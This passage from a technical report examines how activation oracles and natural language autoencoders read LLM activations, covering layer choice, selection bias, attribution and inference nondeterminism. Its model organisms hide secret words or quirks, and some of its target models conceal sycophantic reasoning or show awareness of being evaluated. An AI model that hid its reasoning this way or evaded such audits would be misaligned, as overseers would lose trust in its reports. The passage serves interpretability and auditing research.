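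*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B. Each layer has its own *adapter*, a small network that converts an activation into a form the explaining model can use. The explainer received one activation from a short text and answered questions about the text's category, facts or gist. Its answers generally came closer to the reference answers from the early to the middle layers, and were best overall in the middle-to-late layers. Each adapter was trained on the layer it was tested on, so unfamiliarity with the layer is unlikely to explain the weak early results. Early activations probably contain less of the information needed to answer these questions.

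The layer also matters for methods that don't produce text. AxBench is a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations and steering models towards them. Stanford NLP's leaderboard for it has separate columns for two layers of a two-billion-parameter model and two layers of a nine-billion-parameter model. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it.

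| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean (difference between mean activations) | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Probe (linear classifier) | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned direction) | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Prompt (asking a language model) | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
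| BoW (word counts only) | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

ReFT-r1 ranks first in three columns and sixth of twelve in the last. DiffMean has the best average but doesn't rank first in any column. A paper that tested only layer 20 would recommend a different method from one that tested only layer 31 of the larger model.

However, the columns probably differ in more than the layer. Word counts don't depend on activations, yet their score changes by 0.022 between the two layers of the smaller model, perhaps because the columns use different concepts. ReFT-r1's score falls by 0.097 in the larger model, more than four times as much, so the layer is still the most likely reason for most of that drop.

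The steering results are easier to interpret. In the larger model, the RePS method's score drops from 0.892 at layer 20 to 0.624 at layer 31, while prompting, which doesn't alter any layer directly, scores 1.075 and 1.072. The leaderboard's averages skip missing results, so they should be compared with care. HyperSteer ranks first on average, but it has scores only for layer 20 of each model.

### Reading several layers at once

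Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline NLA on layer 24, but it sometimes did better when they later gave it activations from other layers. For six of the 20 secret words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), it revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer. When the researchers added a concept at layer 12, the NLA also described it more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. In these cases, the information was apparently clear enough in the earlier activations to outweigh the NLA's lack of training on them.

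The oracle results from Torrielli and colleagues, who read the same set of fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models at layer 18, show a similar pattern. All six words are among the seven that their oracle named most often, with accuracies from 52 percent for "flag" to 83 percent for "moon". The two explainers work differently, so the overlap suggests that some secret words become readable earlier in the target model than others. If so, no single read layer is best for all twenty words.

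Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a multilayer NLA. Its verbalizer receives 28 activations from the same token position, one from each layer from 8 to 35:

(h₈, h₉, …, h₃₅)

The reconstructor still rebuilds only *h*₂₄ from the explanation. The additional activations give the verbalizer more information, but training rewards it for mentioning that information only when doing so helps to rebuild *h*₂₄. Calling both versions "the layer-24 NLA" would correctly identify the reconstruction target but hide the fact that they read different sets of layers.

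The multilayer version did better on the six words and on the concept added at layer 12. On the other evaluations, it did about as well as the baseline or better. Bazzani and Mossing don't find the gain on added concepts surprising, since the new input includes the layer where they added them. The gain on the six words also deserves less weight, because the baseline read those words worse at layer 24 than at earlier layers. Results for all twenty words are a fairer measure of the overall benefit.

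They also tried rewarding information from other layers directly by having the reconstructor rebuild layers 24, 20, 16, 12 and 8. One version added four tokens to the reconstructor's input and predicted one layer from each of the last five positions. The other predicted each layer from the reconstructor's own activation at the same depth. Neither version showed a clear benefit.

### Choosing the layer on the test set

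Reporting the best layer from a sweep can also inflate an explainer's score. Suppose an explainer is right 40 percent of the time at each of three layers. An evaluator asks 100 questions at each layer, measures 37, 41 and 45 percent, and reports the 45. The extra five points come from choosing the highest of three noisy measurements, so on 100 new questions the same layer would score 40 percent on average.

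The size of this *selection bias* depends on the number of questions, *n*, and the number of layers, *k*. If all the layers have the same true accuracy *p* and their errors are independent, the best measured score is on average about

p + a_k √(p(1 − p)/n)

where a_k is the average maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for three layers and 2.1 for 36. With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 100, the square root is 0.049, so the best of three layers averages about 44 percent and the best of 36 about 50 percent. In practice, evaluators usually ask the same questions at every layer. The errors then partly coincide and the bias is smaller. It also shrinks when one layer is so much better that it would win on any set of questions.

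Evaluators can avoid the bias by using one set of questions to choose the layer and another to measure the score. They can also fix the layer in advance, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their main tests.

Torrielli and colleagues did both kinds of thing in one study. For Qwen3-8B they kept the customary 50 percent depth. For each of the other oracles they chose the trained layer with the highest accuracy on the secret-word task, which they then used for the main experiment. As a result, the four oracles read at different depths:

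| Target model | Read layer | Depth | How the researchers chose it | Accuracy in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 50 percent | Same depth as in earlier work | 41 percent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 75 percent | Best of three on the task | 23 percent |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 25 percent | Best of three on the task | 22 percent |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 75 percent | Best of three on the task | 43 percent |

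The accuracies are for single free-text answers, over 6,000 samples per oracle. The layer sweep and the main run share 20 secret words, so the main run is not an independent test of the chosen layer. The resulting bias is probably small, at least for Qwen3.6-27B, where the accuracy gap between 50 and 75 percent depth is far too wide to be due to chance.

For the three oracles with a selected layer, accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower in the main run than in the sweep. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because choosing among three equally good layers would inflate the sweep accuracy by about four points or less under the formula above. The sweep also used only five prompts to the target model, compared with 100 in the main run, and those five may have been easier than average. Selection bias matters more for the best layer overall, because its accuracy is the maximum of 36 to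 64 noisy measurements. Its lead of three to five points over the best trained layer may be partly due to chance.

These layer choices do little harm to the study's main purpose, comparing ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, because all the methods for one oracle read the same layer. They do affect comparisons between oracles. Gemma-3-27B scored two points higher than Qwen3-8B, but its score comes from the best of three layers, while Qwen3-8B's comes from a layer fixed in advance. In the sweep, Qwen3-8B was most accurate between layers 22 and 30, which are later than the layer used, so the two-point lead doesn't show which oracle is better at its best layer.

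### Converting between layer numbers

Even when it is clear which layer a number refers to, it can point to two different activations. Programmers usually count a model's layers from 0, while ordinary descriptions count from 1, and the software library's list of hidden states also includes the embeddings. For Qwen3-8B, with its 36 layers, "layer 18" could have any of these meanings:

| Convention | Activation meant | Entry in the library's list | Share of layers completed |
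|---|---|---|---|
| Output of layer 18, counting from 0 | After the nineteenth layer | 19 | 52.8 percent |
| Output of layer 18, counting from 1 | After the eighteenth layer | 18 | 50 percent |
| Entry 18, with the embeddings as entry 0 | After the eighteenth layer | 18 | 50 percent |
| Input to layer 18, counting from 0 | After the eighteenth layer | 18 | 50 percent |

Karvonen and colleagues count layers from 0, so the "layer 1" where they insert activations is the oracle's second layer. Bazzani and Mossing probably also count from 0, because their multilayer input ends at layer 35, which is the last of 36 layers under that numbering. Their layer 24 would then be the output of the twenty-fifth layer.

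Percentages make it easier to compare models of different sizes, since layer 27 is 75 percent of the way through a 36-layer model and 84 percent of the way through a 32-layer one. But they need a rounding rule. The trained layers that Torrielli and colleagues list fit the formula

layer number = ⌊depth × number of layers⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For Gemma-2-9B, with 42 layers, 25 percent gives 10.5 and therefore layer 10, and 75 percent gives 31.5 and therefore layer 31. Someone who rounded halves up would read layers 11 and 32, which the oracle never saw in training.

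Converting a layer number to a percentage and back can also change the number. Bauer and colleagues describe layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, as 62 percent depth, and 0.62 × 36 = 22.3 rounds down to 22. But 22 divided by 36 is 61.1 percent, and a reader who rounded that to 61 percent would get 0.61 × 36 = 21.96, which rounds down to layer 21. The 65 percent depth that Bauer and colleagues recommend gives layer 23.

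An error of one layer probably makes little difference in the middle of a wide readable region, because neighbouring activations are similar. It could matter more at the edge of a region, or in an NLA, whose score depends on the distance to one particular layer's activations. An oracle's prompt also states the read layer, so a user who collects the right activation but copies its position from the library's list into the prompt will give the oracle the wrong layer number. A description such as "the output of layer 18 of 36, counting from 0" avoids these problems.

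## What a difference between two scores can be attributed to

An explainer's training and the layer it reads can both affect its score, so a low score or a gap between two scores can have several causes. Readers often treat the result as a fact about the base model only. For example, if an explainer for Qwen3-8B fails to detect something, they conclude that Qwen3-8B doesn't represent it.

### From a failed explainer to the base model

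Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model recognises test questions as tests. The auditor gives an activation oracle some activations from the model while it reads such a question, and the oracle answers that the model notices nothing unusual. To conclude that the base model doesn't represent being tested, the auditor has to assume all of the following:

1. If the base model represents the information, the target model does too.
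2. If the target model represents it, the supplied activations contain it.
3. If the supplied activations contain it, the oracle can extract it.
4. If the oracle extracts it, the oracle states it in its answer.
5. If the answer states it, the test marks the answer as correct.

The argument is valid. If the assumptions hold, a base model that represents the information will lead to a correct mark, so an incorrect mark means the base model does not represent it. But any of the assumptions can be false, and the score does not show which one is.

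The supplied activations may lack information that the model holds at another layer. For example, the secret-word oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was barely better than chance halfway through the model but did better at three-quarters depth. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that each of Anthropic's Claude NLAs reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so its explanations can't include anything the model encodes only at other depths. They worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts would treat the absence of an explanation as clearing the model.

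The explainer may also omit the information because training did not reward reporting it. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs mentioned certain mathematical techniques less often later in training.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case in which training made an oracle worse at reporting a secret word. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for the secret-word game, with words such as "leaf" and "moon". They then used the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues to train some oracles on activations from the ordinary Qwen3-8B and others on activations from the fine-tuned copies. All the oracles read layer 18. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy became worse at finding "leaf".

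| Source of the oracle's training activations | Names the exact word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 94 percent | 99 percent |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71 percent | 86 percent |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35 percent | 51 percent |

These figures are for copies that gave clues readily and were fine-tuned only on the game. Copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word were harder for every oracle, and the oracles differed less on them.

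Other oracles read the same words from the same target models, so missing information can't explain the 35 percent. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect the word in a set of activations. The probes could still detect it inside the failing oracle, so the word seems to have reached the oracle but been lost before the answer. Because the word was present throughout training, it never helped to distinguish one example from another, and the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

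All the oracles in the table have the same base model, layer and recipe. An auditor who had only the worst one would have found little evidence of a word that another oracle finds almost every time.

How much a failure should change the auditor's mind depends on how often the explainer misses information that is there. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a failure = odds before × P(failure | present) / P(failure | absent)

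where the odds are those that the activations contain the word. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds, and the oracle never names the right word by accident, so P(failure | absent) is 1. The best oracle in the table misses the word 6 percent of the time. One failure by that oracle lowers the probability that the word is present from 50 to about 6 percent. The worst oracle misses it 65 percent of the time, and its failure lowers the probability only to about 39 percent. Repeating the question adds less than the formula suggests, because an oracle that misses a word once will probably miss it again.

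For most explainers, nobody has measured how often they miss the kind of information the auditor is looking for. An auditor can estimate this by planting a similar fact in the target model and checking whether the explainer finds it.

### Where a correct answer comes from

A success doesn't prove that the activations contained the fact the explainer reported, because the explainer may have got it from somewhere else. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) describes two ways this happens. In text inversion, the oracle answers from the nearby words. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own weights without using the activations at all.

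Jakkli and colleagues tested the public Qwen3 oracles on three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three. In one, the target model had read an arithmetic problem but not yet begun its answer, and the oracle had to predict the answer. The oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another, the target model had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell these justifications from honest ones. The last task used logic puzzles with a key fact missing, and the oracle couldn't identify what the target model was confused about.

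The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But a follow-up experiment with edited reasoning suggested that their correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so it has learned the same censored facts and can state them without reading the activations.

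The oracles did have some success on tasks closer to their training. They detected when researchers had slightly steered the target model, before the effect appeared in its text, and they could select the most likely reason for backtracking from a list.

In an earlier study, *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested older explainers for the same problems. They asked whether the explainers' answers contain anything that a reader of the input text couldn't have worked out. They examined two methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model that hasn't been fine-tuned. The questions were about everyday facts, such as the currency of a country named in the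 input. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question but no activations.

| Method | Input besides the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations at every position | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary copy | The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are averages over six categories of fact. The ordinary copy did at least as well as the explainers without access to any activations, so a high score on these questions can't show that an explainer reveals how the target model works.

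Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues then checked whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations, and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This two-step method also averages 0.64 over the same six categories. LIT's score therefore doesn't rule out that LIT works this way internally, though it may not.

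To test whether explainers were answering from their own knowledge, researchers invented people and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. At first, the facts fit the stereotypes associated with each name, and LIT correctly named the person's favourite board game 42 percent of the time and favourite kind of music 33 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the scores fell to 1 and 6 percent. The explainers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the explainers were evidently guessing from the names.

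In a third version, both the names and the facts were fantasy, and the explainers scored zero on every question. They still scored zero when the researchers simplified the task and gave the LIT explainer similar biographies to learn from. Yet a linear probe found the right fact 25 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. So the activations contained some of the information, and the explainers' failure didn't mean that the target model hadn't learned it.

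Neither problem explains every success. In one of Bersia and Gaintseva's tests, the fine-tuned copy had to write a fixed or uninformative text, and the oracle trained on ordinary Qwen3-8B still did well on the cooperative copies. The text gave no clue to the secret word, and the oracle had no prior information about which word a copy was hiding, so the activations are the only plausible source.

Jakkli and colleagues recommend two standard checks: tasks on which text inversion can't help, and a run without any activations. If the score stays the same without activations, the explainer is answering from the question and its own knowledge. A separate run, in which an ordinary model reads the full text, tests whether the activations add anything for someone who already has the text. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on text in place of activations, with the same objective as their oracles,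 and it performed similarly. They consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. They note that oracles would remain useful for showing that a particular activation contains a particular fact, even if a reader of the text could do equally well.

Šekrst and Geld argue that an NLA's high reconstruction score shows only that the reconstructor can tell which activation an explanation stands for. The explanation may still be false, as in the NLA whose warm-up texts were all untrue. An intervention gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a planned rhyme and reconstructed an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activations, the line ended on "mouse" about half the time.

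Even an intervention may not establish what an activation represents. References to being tested appear often in Claude's NLA explanations, and their frequency changes as expected when researchers make prompts more realistic or steer the model. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same changes would occur if the activation encoded only artificial wording or benchmark formatting. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use than to the claim that it believes it is being tested.

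### How the test changes the score

The auditor's last assumption was that the test would detect a correct answer. On yes-or-no questions it often doesn't, because oracles made from Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. When Bauer and colleagues asked Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle whether a chain of thought was sycophantic (bent towards the user's opinion), its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But the oracle also gives "Yes" and "No" numerical scores before it answers, and the margin between the two was usually higher for sycophantic reasoning.

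The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the margins of "Yes" over "No" are −1 and −3 for two sycophantic texts and −2 and −4 for two honest ones. All four are negative, so the oracle answers "No" each time and its accuracy is 50 percent. But the sycophantic text has the higher margin in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. In the real test, the AUC was 0.83.

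Bauer and colleagues therefore attribute much of the near-chance result on sycophancy to the choice of metric. The metric can't explain the arithmetic result, since an oracle that repeats the same numbers isn't close to the right answer under any threshold. AUC also doesn't provide the threshold an auditor needs to classify a single text, and choosing one takes labelled examples.

The wording of the question matters for the same reason. In their post on the benchmark, Bauer and colleagues report that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" rather than "sycophantic" can easily change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stays fairly stable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test with similar safeguards, in which researchers asked an oracle whether the target model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They gave the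 two options in both orders, compared the scores of the two answers rather than counting answers, and read the model at three depths.

The number of activations also affects the result. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded the oracle's answers out of 5.

| Token positions supplied | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Last 1 | 1.26 |
| Last 5 | 1.54 |
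| Last 20 | 1.94 |
| Last 50 | 2.10 |

With activations from 20 positions, the oracle scored about as well as an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text. Researchers who supplied one activation would report that the oracle is worse than reading the text, and those who supplied 50 would report that it is better. The higher score with 50 doesn't prove that the oracle reads deeper information from the longer window, because it can also recover more of the text from 50 activations.

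Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In the study of everyday facts, Patchscopes inserted each activation into every layer of the copy and was counted as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. It scored 73 percent this way on questions about an athlete's sport, but only 16 percent with one read layer and one insertion layer. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Reading the same activations, the same oracle named the word correctly 46.6 percent of the time without this filter and 94.3 percent with it, but the filter kept only 19.4 percent of the cases.

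### Attributing the gain on AObench

When researchers score two explainers on the same test, they can try to work out how much of the gap comes from each difference in how the explainers were made. The Qwen3-8B oracles on AObench are a good example, because Bauer and colleagues tested several changes one at a time. The full recipe scored 0.191 higher than the baseline.

| Change made on its own | Gain |
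|---|---|
| New conversational dataset | 0.066 |
| Text generated by Qwen for the word-prediction task | 0.030 |
| Activations from five neighbouring layers | 0.050 |
| Sum of these gains | 0.146 |
| Full recipe | 0.191 |
| Remainder | 0.045 |

The remainder includes the gain from doubling the injection strength, which the team calls marginal and shows only in a chart. If the five-layer gain of 0.050 is measured from layer 22 rather than layer 18, the layers account for 0.075 and the remainder shrinks to 0.020.

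The rest may be *interaction*, which means that the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. For two changes A and B, the interaction is

I = S(A and B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither)

where S is the score. If the changes don't affect each other, I is zero and their separate gains add up. A positive interaction between the new dataset and the extra layers is plausible. The new questions ask about reasoning that Qwen hasn't written yet, and several layers may contain more information about that reasoning than one. The dataset and the Qwen-generated text probably interact negatively, because their benefits overlap. If so, the positive interactions must be larger than the remainder suggests.

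Noise could also produce the remainder, because its calculation combines five measured scores:

remainder = S(full) − S(dataset) − S(text) − S(layers) + 2 S(baseline)

If the scores had independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01, the remainder's standard error would be √8 × 0.01, or about 0.028. A remainder of 0.045 would then be only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

When changes interact, each one's share of the total gain depends on the order in which they are added. The new dataset accounts for about a third of the gain when added first, but it might account for more or less when added last. Averaging over all possible orders gives each change a single number, but this is a convention for dividing the credit and doesn't predict what the change would do in another recipe.

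A crossed design would separate these effects. In its simplest form, researchers would train oracles with the old and the new recipe, each at two layers, with three random seeds for every combination. This makes twelve oracles, all of which take the same test with the same questions. The score of an oracle with recipe *r*, layer *l* and seed *s* is then

S = average + effect of *r* + effect of *l* + interaction of *r* and *l* + variation due to *s*

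If the new recipe scores higher by the same amount at both layers, the gap can be attributed to the recipe. If it scores higher at one layer and lower at the other, the results support only claims about that recipe at a specific layer. The repeated seeds show how large a gap chance alone can produce. With three seeds per combination, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.15 times the spread between seeds, so an interaction of 0.045 would be clearly distinguishable from chance if that spread were below about 0.02.

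Twelve runs of 50 million tokens would take roughly 90 hours on one H100 at the original oracle's training speed. Testing all sixteen combinations of the four changes, with three seeds each, would take 48 runs and about 370 hours. The versions with five layers would take longer.

### The checkpoint of the target model

The experiments on AObench vary the explainer and mostly keep the target models the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) varies the target models. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained to behave oddly, so that they know what an interpretability method should find. The secret-word models are an example.

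The team made 61 model organisms from OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B-IT, which have about one billion weights each. One group had learned false facts about baking cakes, another favoured Italian food, and a third brought up submarines whenever the topic was military. Within each group, the team used up to seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed the behaviour about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of a reference model. An oracle then answered questions about activations from unrelated prompts, and a language model that hadn't been told the behaviour tried to identify it from the oracle's answers.

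The success rate varied widely within each group, although the models behaved in almost the same way. The largest drop came from distillation, in which the researchers trained a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the behaviour.

| How the target model acquired the behaviour | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1 percent |
| Distillation, average of all teachers | 16.3 percent |
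| Distillation from a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9 percent |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents about the behaviour | 21.7 percent |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6 percent |

Mixing unrelated text into the training data had less consistent effects. Earlier work had found that it hides a behaviour from interpretability methods. In eight comparisons with oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data hardly affected the results, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the large differences between methods. But they tested the order only on the cake models, whose behaviour was hard to detect anyway.

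The form of the test also mattered here. The oracle did about equally well on all the variants when it received activations from the models that favour Italian food, but its scores differed sharply between variants when it received the difference between those activations and the original model's. A researcher who used only the first test would have concluded that the training method makes no difference to an oracle.

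Szablewski and colleagues show that the same method can score very differently on two target models that share a base model and a behaviour. They advise against generalising from models trained in only one way. Their own models are very small and have harmless quirks, so the results may differ in larger ones.

An audit in another field, machine unlearning, shows how an average can hide differences between checkpoints. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) studied image classifiers that other researchers had put through unlearning and released. These networks store a running mean and variance for each channel, which are computed from the data passing through during training, not learned by adjusting the weights. The releases don't record which data produced the stored values.

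Shen and Li first confirmed that 263 checkpoints reproduced their published numbers. For 221 of them, they recomputed the stored means and variances ten times from data the models were supposed to keep, without changing any trained weights. In 47 of these, accuracy on the removed data rose by more than 1.2 percentage points in all ten repetitions. One unlearning method showed no meaningful change on average, but accuracy changed by more than 1.2 points in 8 of its 45 checkpoints.

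In one checkpoint, the gap between two accuracies rose from 0.041 to 0.057. The benchmark's limit is 0.05, so a model that had passed would now fail. Such reversals were rare. Twelve verdicts changed, and in only four of those cases was the change larger than the recomputation can cause in models with nothing removed.

The shifts occurred because the weights had changed during unlearning and the stored values no longer fitted them. Shen and Li tested whether the stored values still carried traces of the removed data by exchanging kept records for removed ones while holding the number of records constant. Accuracy rose by at most 0.057 points on average, so such traces do not explain the shifts.

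Language models normally use a different kind of normalisation and have no such stored values, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much an explainer's score will shift. For explainers too, though, a finding that oracles of a certain type score well on average doesn't guarantee that the one an auditor has downloaded does.

### When a claim about the base model is justified

Someone deciding whether to trust Qwen3-8B may have little use for a statement about one adapter reading one layer. If researchers reported only on checkpoints, readers would have to generalise to the model themselves, with less information than the researchers have. Researchers can justify a claim about the base model, but the evidence they need depends on the claim.

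A single explainer can be enough to show that a model represents something. The activations it reads have to come from the base model, not a fine-tuned variant. The explainer should fail without the activations, and so should a reader given only the text. One success under these controls shows that the information is there, even if other explainers miss it. The case is stronger if an intervention changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

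No finite set of tests can show that a model doesn't represent something, because a researcher would need to rule out every place where it could be and every way of reading it. A failure to find it becomes informative when the researcher has tried explainers with different training and a linear probe, covering all the layers and many token positions. The same methods should also find a comparable fact that the researcher has planted. Even then, the researcher can conclude only that these methods found nothing.

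Researchers should repeat a comparison across whatever their claim covers. To show that one recipe is better for Qwen3-8B, they need to compare recipes across several seeds and layers. They need target models trained in different ways to show that a method detects hidden behaviour, which is why Szablewski and colleagues recommend including distilled models and matching how strongly the models show the behaviour. Recipes and training methods have no natural population to sample from, so even a broad claim should list the ones the researchers tried.

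| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| One oracle fails at one layer | "Oracle A did not find X in the layer-18 activations of checkpoint B." |
| Several kinds of explainer and a probe fail at every layer but find a planted fact | "None of the methods tested found X in checkpoint B, although all of them found a comparable planted fact." |
| One oracle succeeds on ordinary Qwen3-8B, and the controls without activations fail | "Qwen3-8B's activations contain information about X that its input text does not give away." |
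| One recipe wins with every seed and at every layer tested | "For oracles made from Qwen3-8B, recipe B scored higher than recipe A at layers 18 and 22." |
| A method succeeds on target models trained in many ways | "The method detected this behaviour in models of this size under all seven training methods tested." |

The narrow wordings are only a few words longer than the misleading ones, as in "An oracle made from Qwen3-8B with the full recipe scores 0.435 on AObench" instead of "Qwen3-8B scores 0.435 on AObench".

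## How the same weights give different results on different software and hardware

An evaluator can repeat an evaluation with the same checkpoint, read layer and test and still get a different score. To produce an output, a computer multiplies and adds billions of the numbers stored in the weight files, and the result depends slightly on the number format, the order of the additions and the software settings. These slight differences can change the model's answer.

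### Rounding and the order of addition

Evaluators commonly run open models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. From 256 to 512, the numbers it can store are two apart, so it has 256 and 258 but not 257. When a result falls exactly halfway between two neighbours, the usual rule picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which in this case is 256. The sum 256 + 1 + 1 therefore depends on which addition comes first:

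(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps ten binary digits after the leading 1, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Both give 258 in either order, but longer sums and larger numbers can cause the same problem in these formats.

Real GPU programs often keep the running total in FP32 and round only the final result to 16 bits, so they would rarely make an error as large as the one in this example. But the order of addition can still change the result. If two orders give 257.0000 and 257.0001 in FP32, rounding to bfloat16 turns the first into 256 and the second into 258.

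### From server load to a different answer

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of arithmetic operations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces changes in that order between identical requests to the number of other people using the server.

A server combines requests that arrive at about the same time into a *batch* and runs them through the model together, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Each operation runs as a *kernel*, a GPU program that divides the work among many cores. With a large batch, each core can take whole rows of the calculation and add up each row in one fixed order. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and combines their partial sums at the end, which adds the same numbers in a different order.

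The new order slightly alters the *logits*, the scores that the model converts into a probability for each possible next token. This usually doesn't change the output, because one token is well ahead, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of a model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Both runs used *greedy decoding* (temperature 0), which always picks the most likely token, so they continued with different words. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers can become very different.

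A single rounding step may have caused this. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32.

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

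Yuan and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, in which the order of addition depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and returned identical bits each time. The operations that run a language model rarely depend on which core finishes first. A server that received the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but an individual user can't arrange this because they don't control other users' requests.

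### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each row in the same order whatever the batch size. This required changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention was the hardest, because kernels usually split the stored tokens into a number of pieces that suits the available cores. For example, an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250. The new kernel fixes the piece size at 256 instead, so it splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many other requests are running.

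With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the model runs more slowly. The team timed 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each on one GPU running Qwen3-8B with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

| Configuration | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 26 seconds |
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | 55 seconds |
| With an improved attention kernel | 42 seconds |

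The improved version takes about 60 percent longer than ordinary vLLM. Matrix multiplication loses about 20 percent of its speed, and the team attributes much of the remaining slowdown to an attention component not yet optimised for vLLM.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, another serving program, also gives varying output at temperature 0. LMSYS attributes the variation to changing batch sizes and a cache that reuses earlier computation for the beginning of a prompt, and builds on the batch-invariant kernels to make SGLang deterministic.

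Batch-invariant kernels make runs repeatable on one type of GPU with one software version, but another type may still give different bits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which is designed to remove this difference. It restricts all arithmetic to one standard operation that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. An international standard defines the result, so every chip that follows the standard should return the same bits.

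### Batch size, GPU count and GPU type

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences change benchmark scores. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted their study under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The standard deviation of each model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics test, was:

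| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
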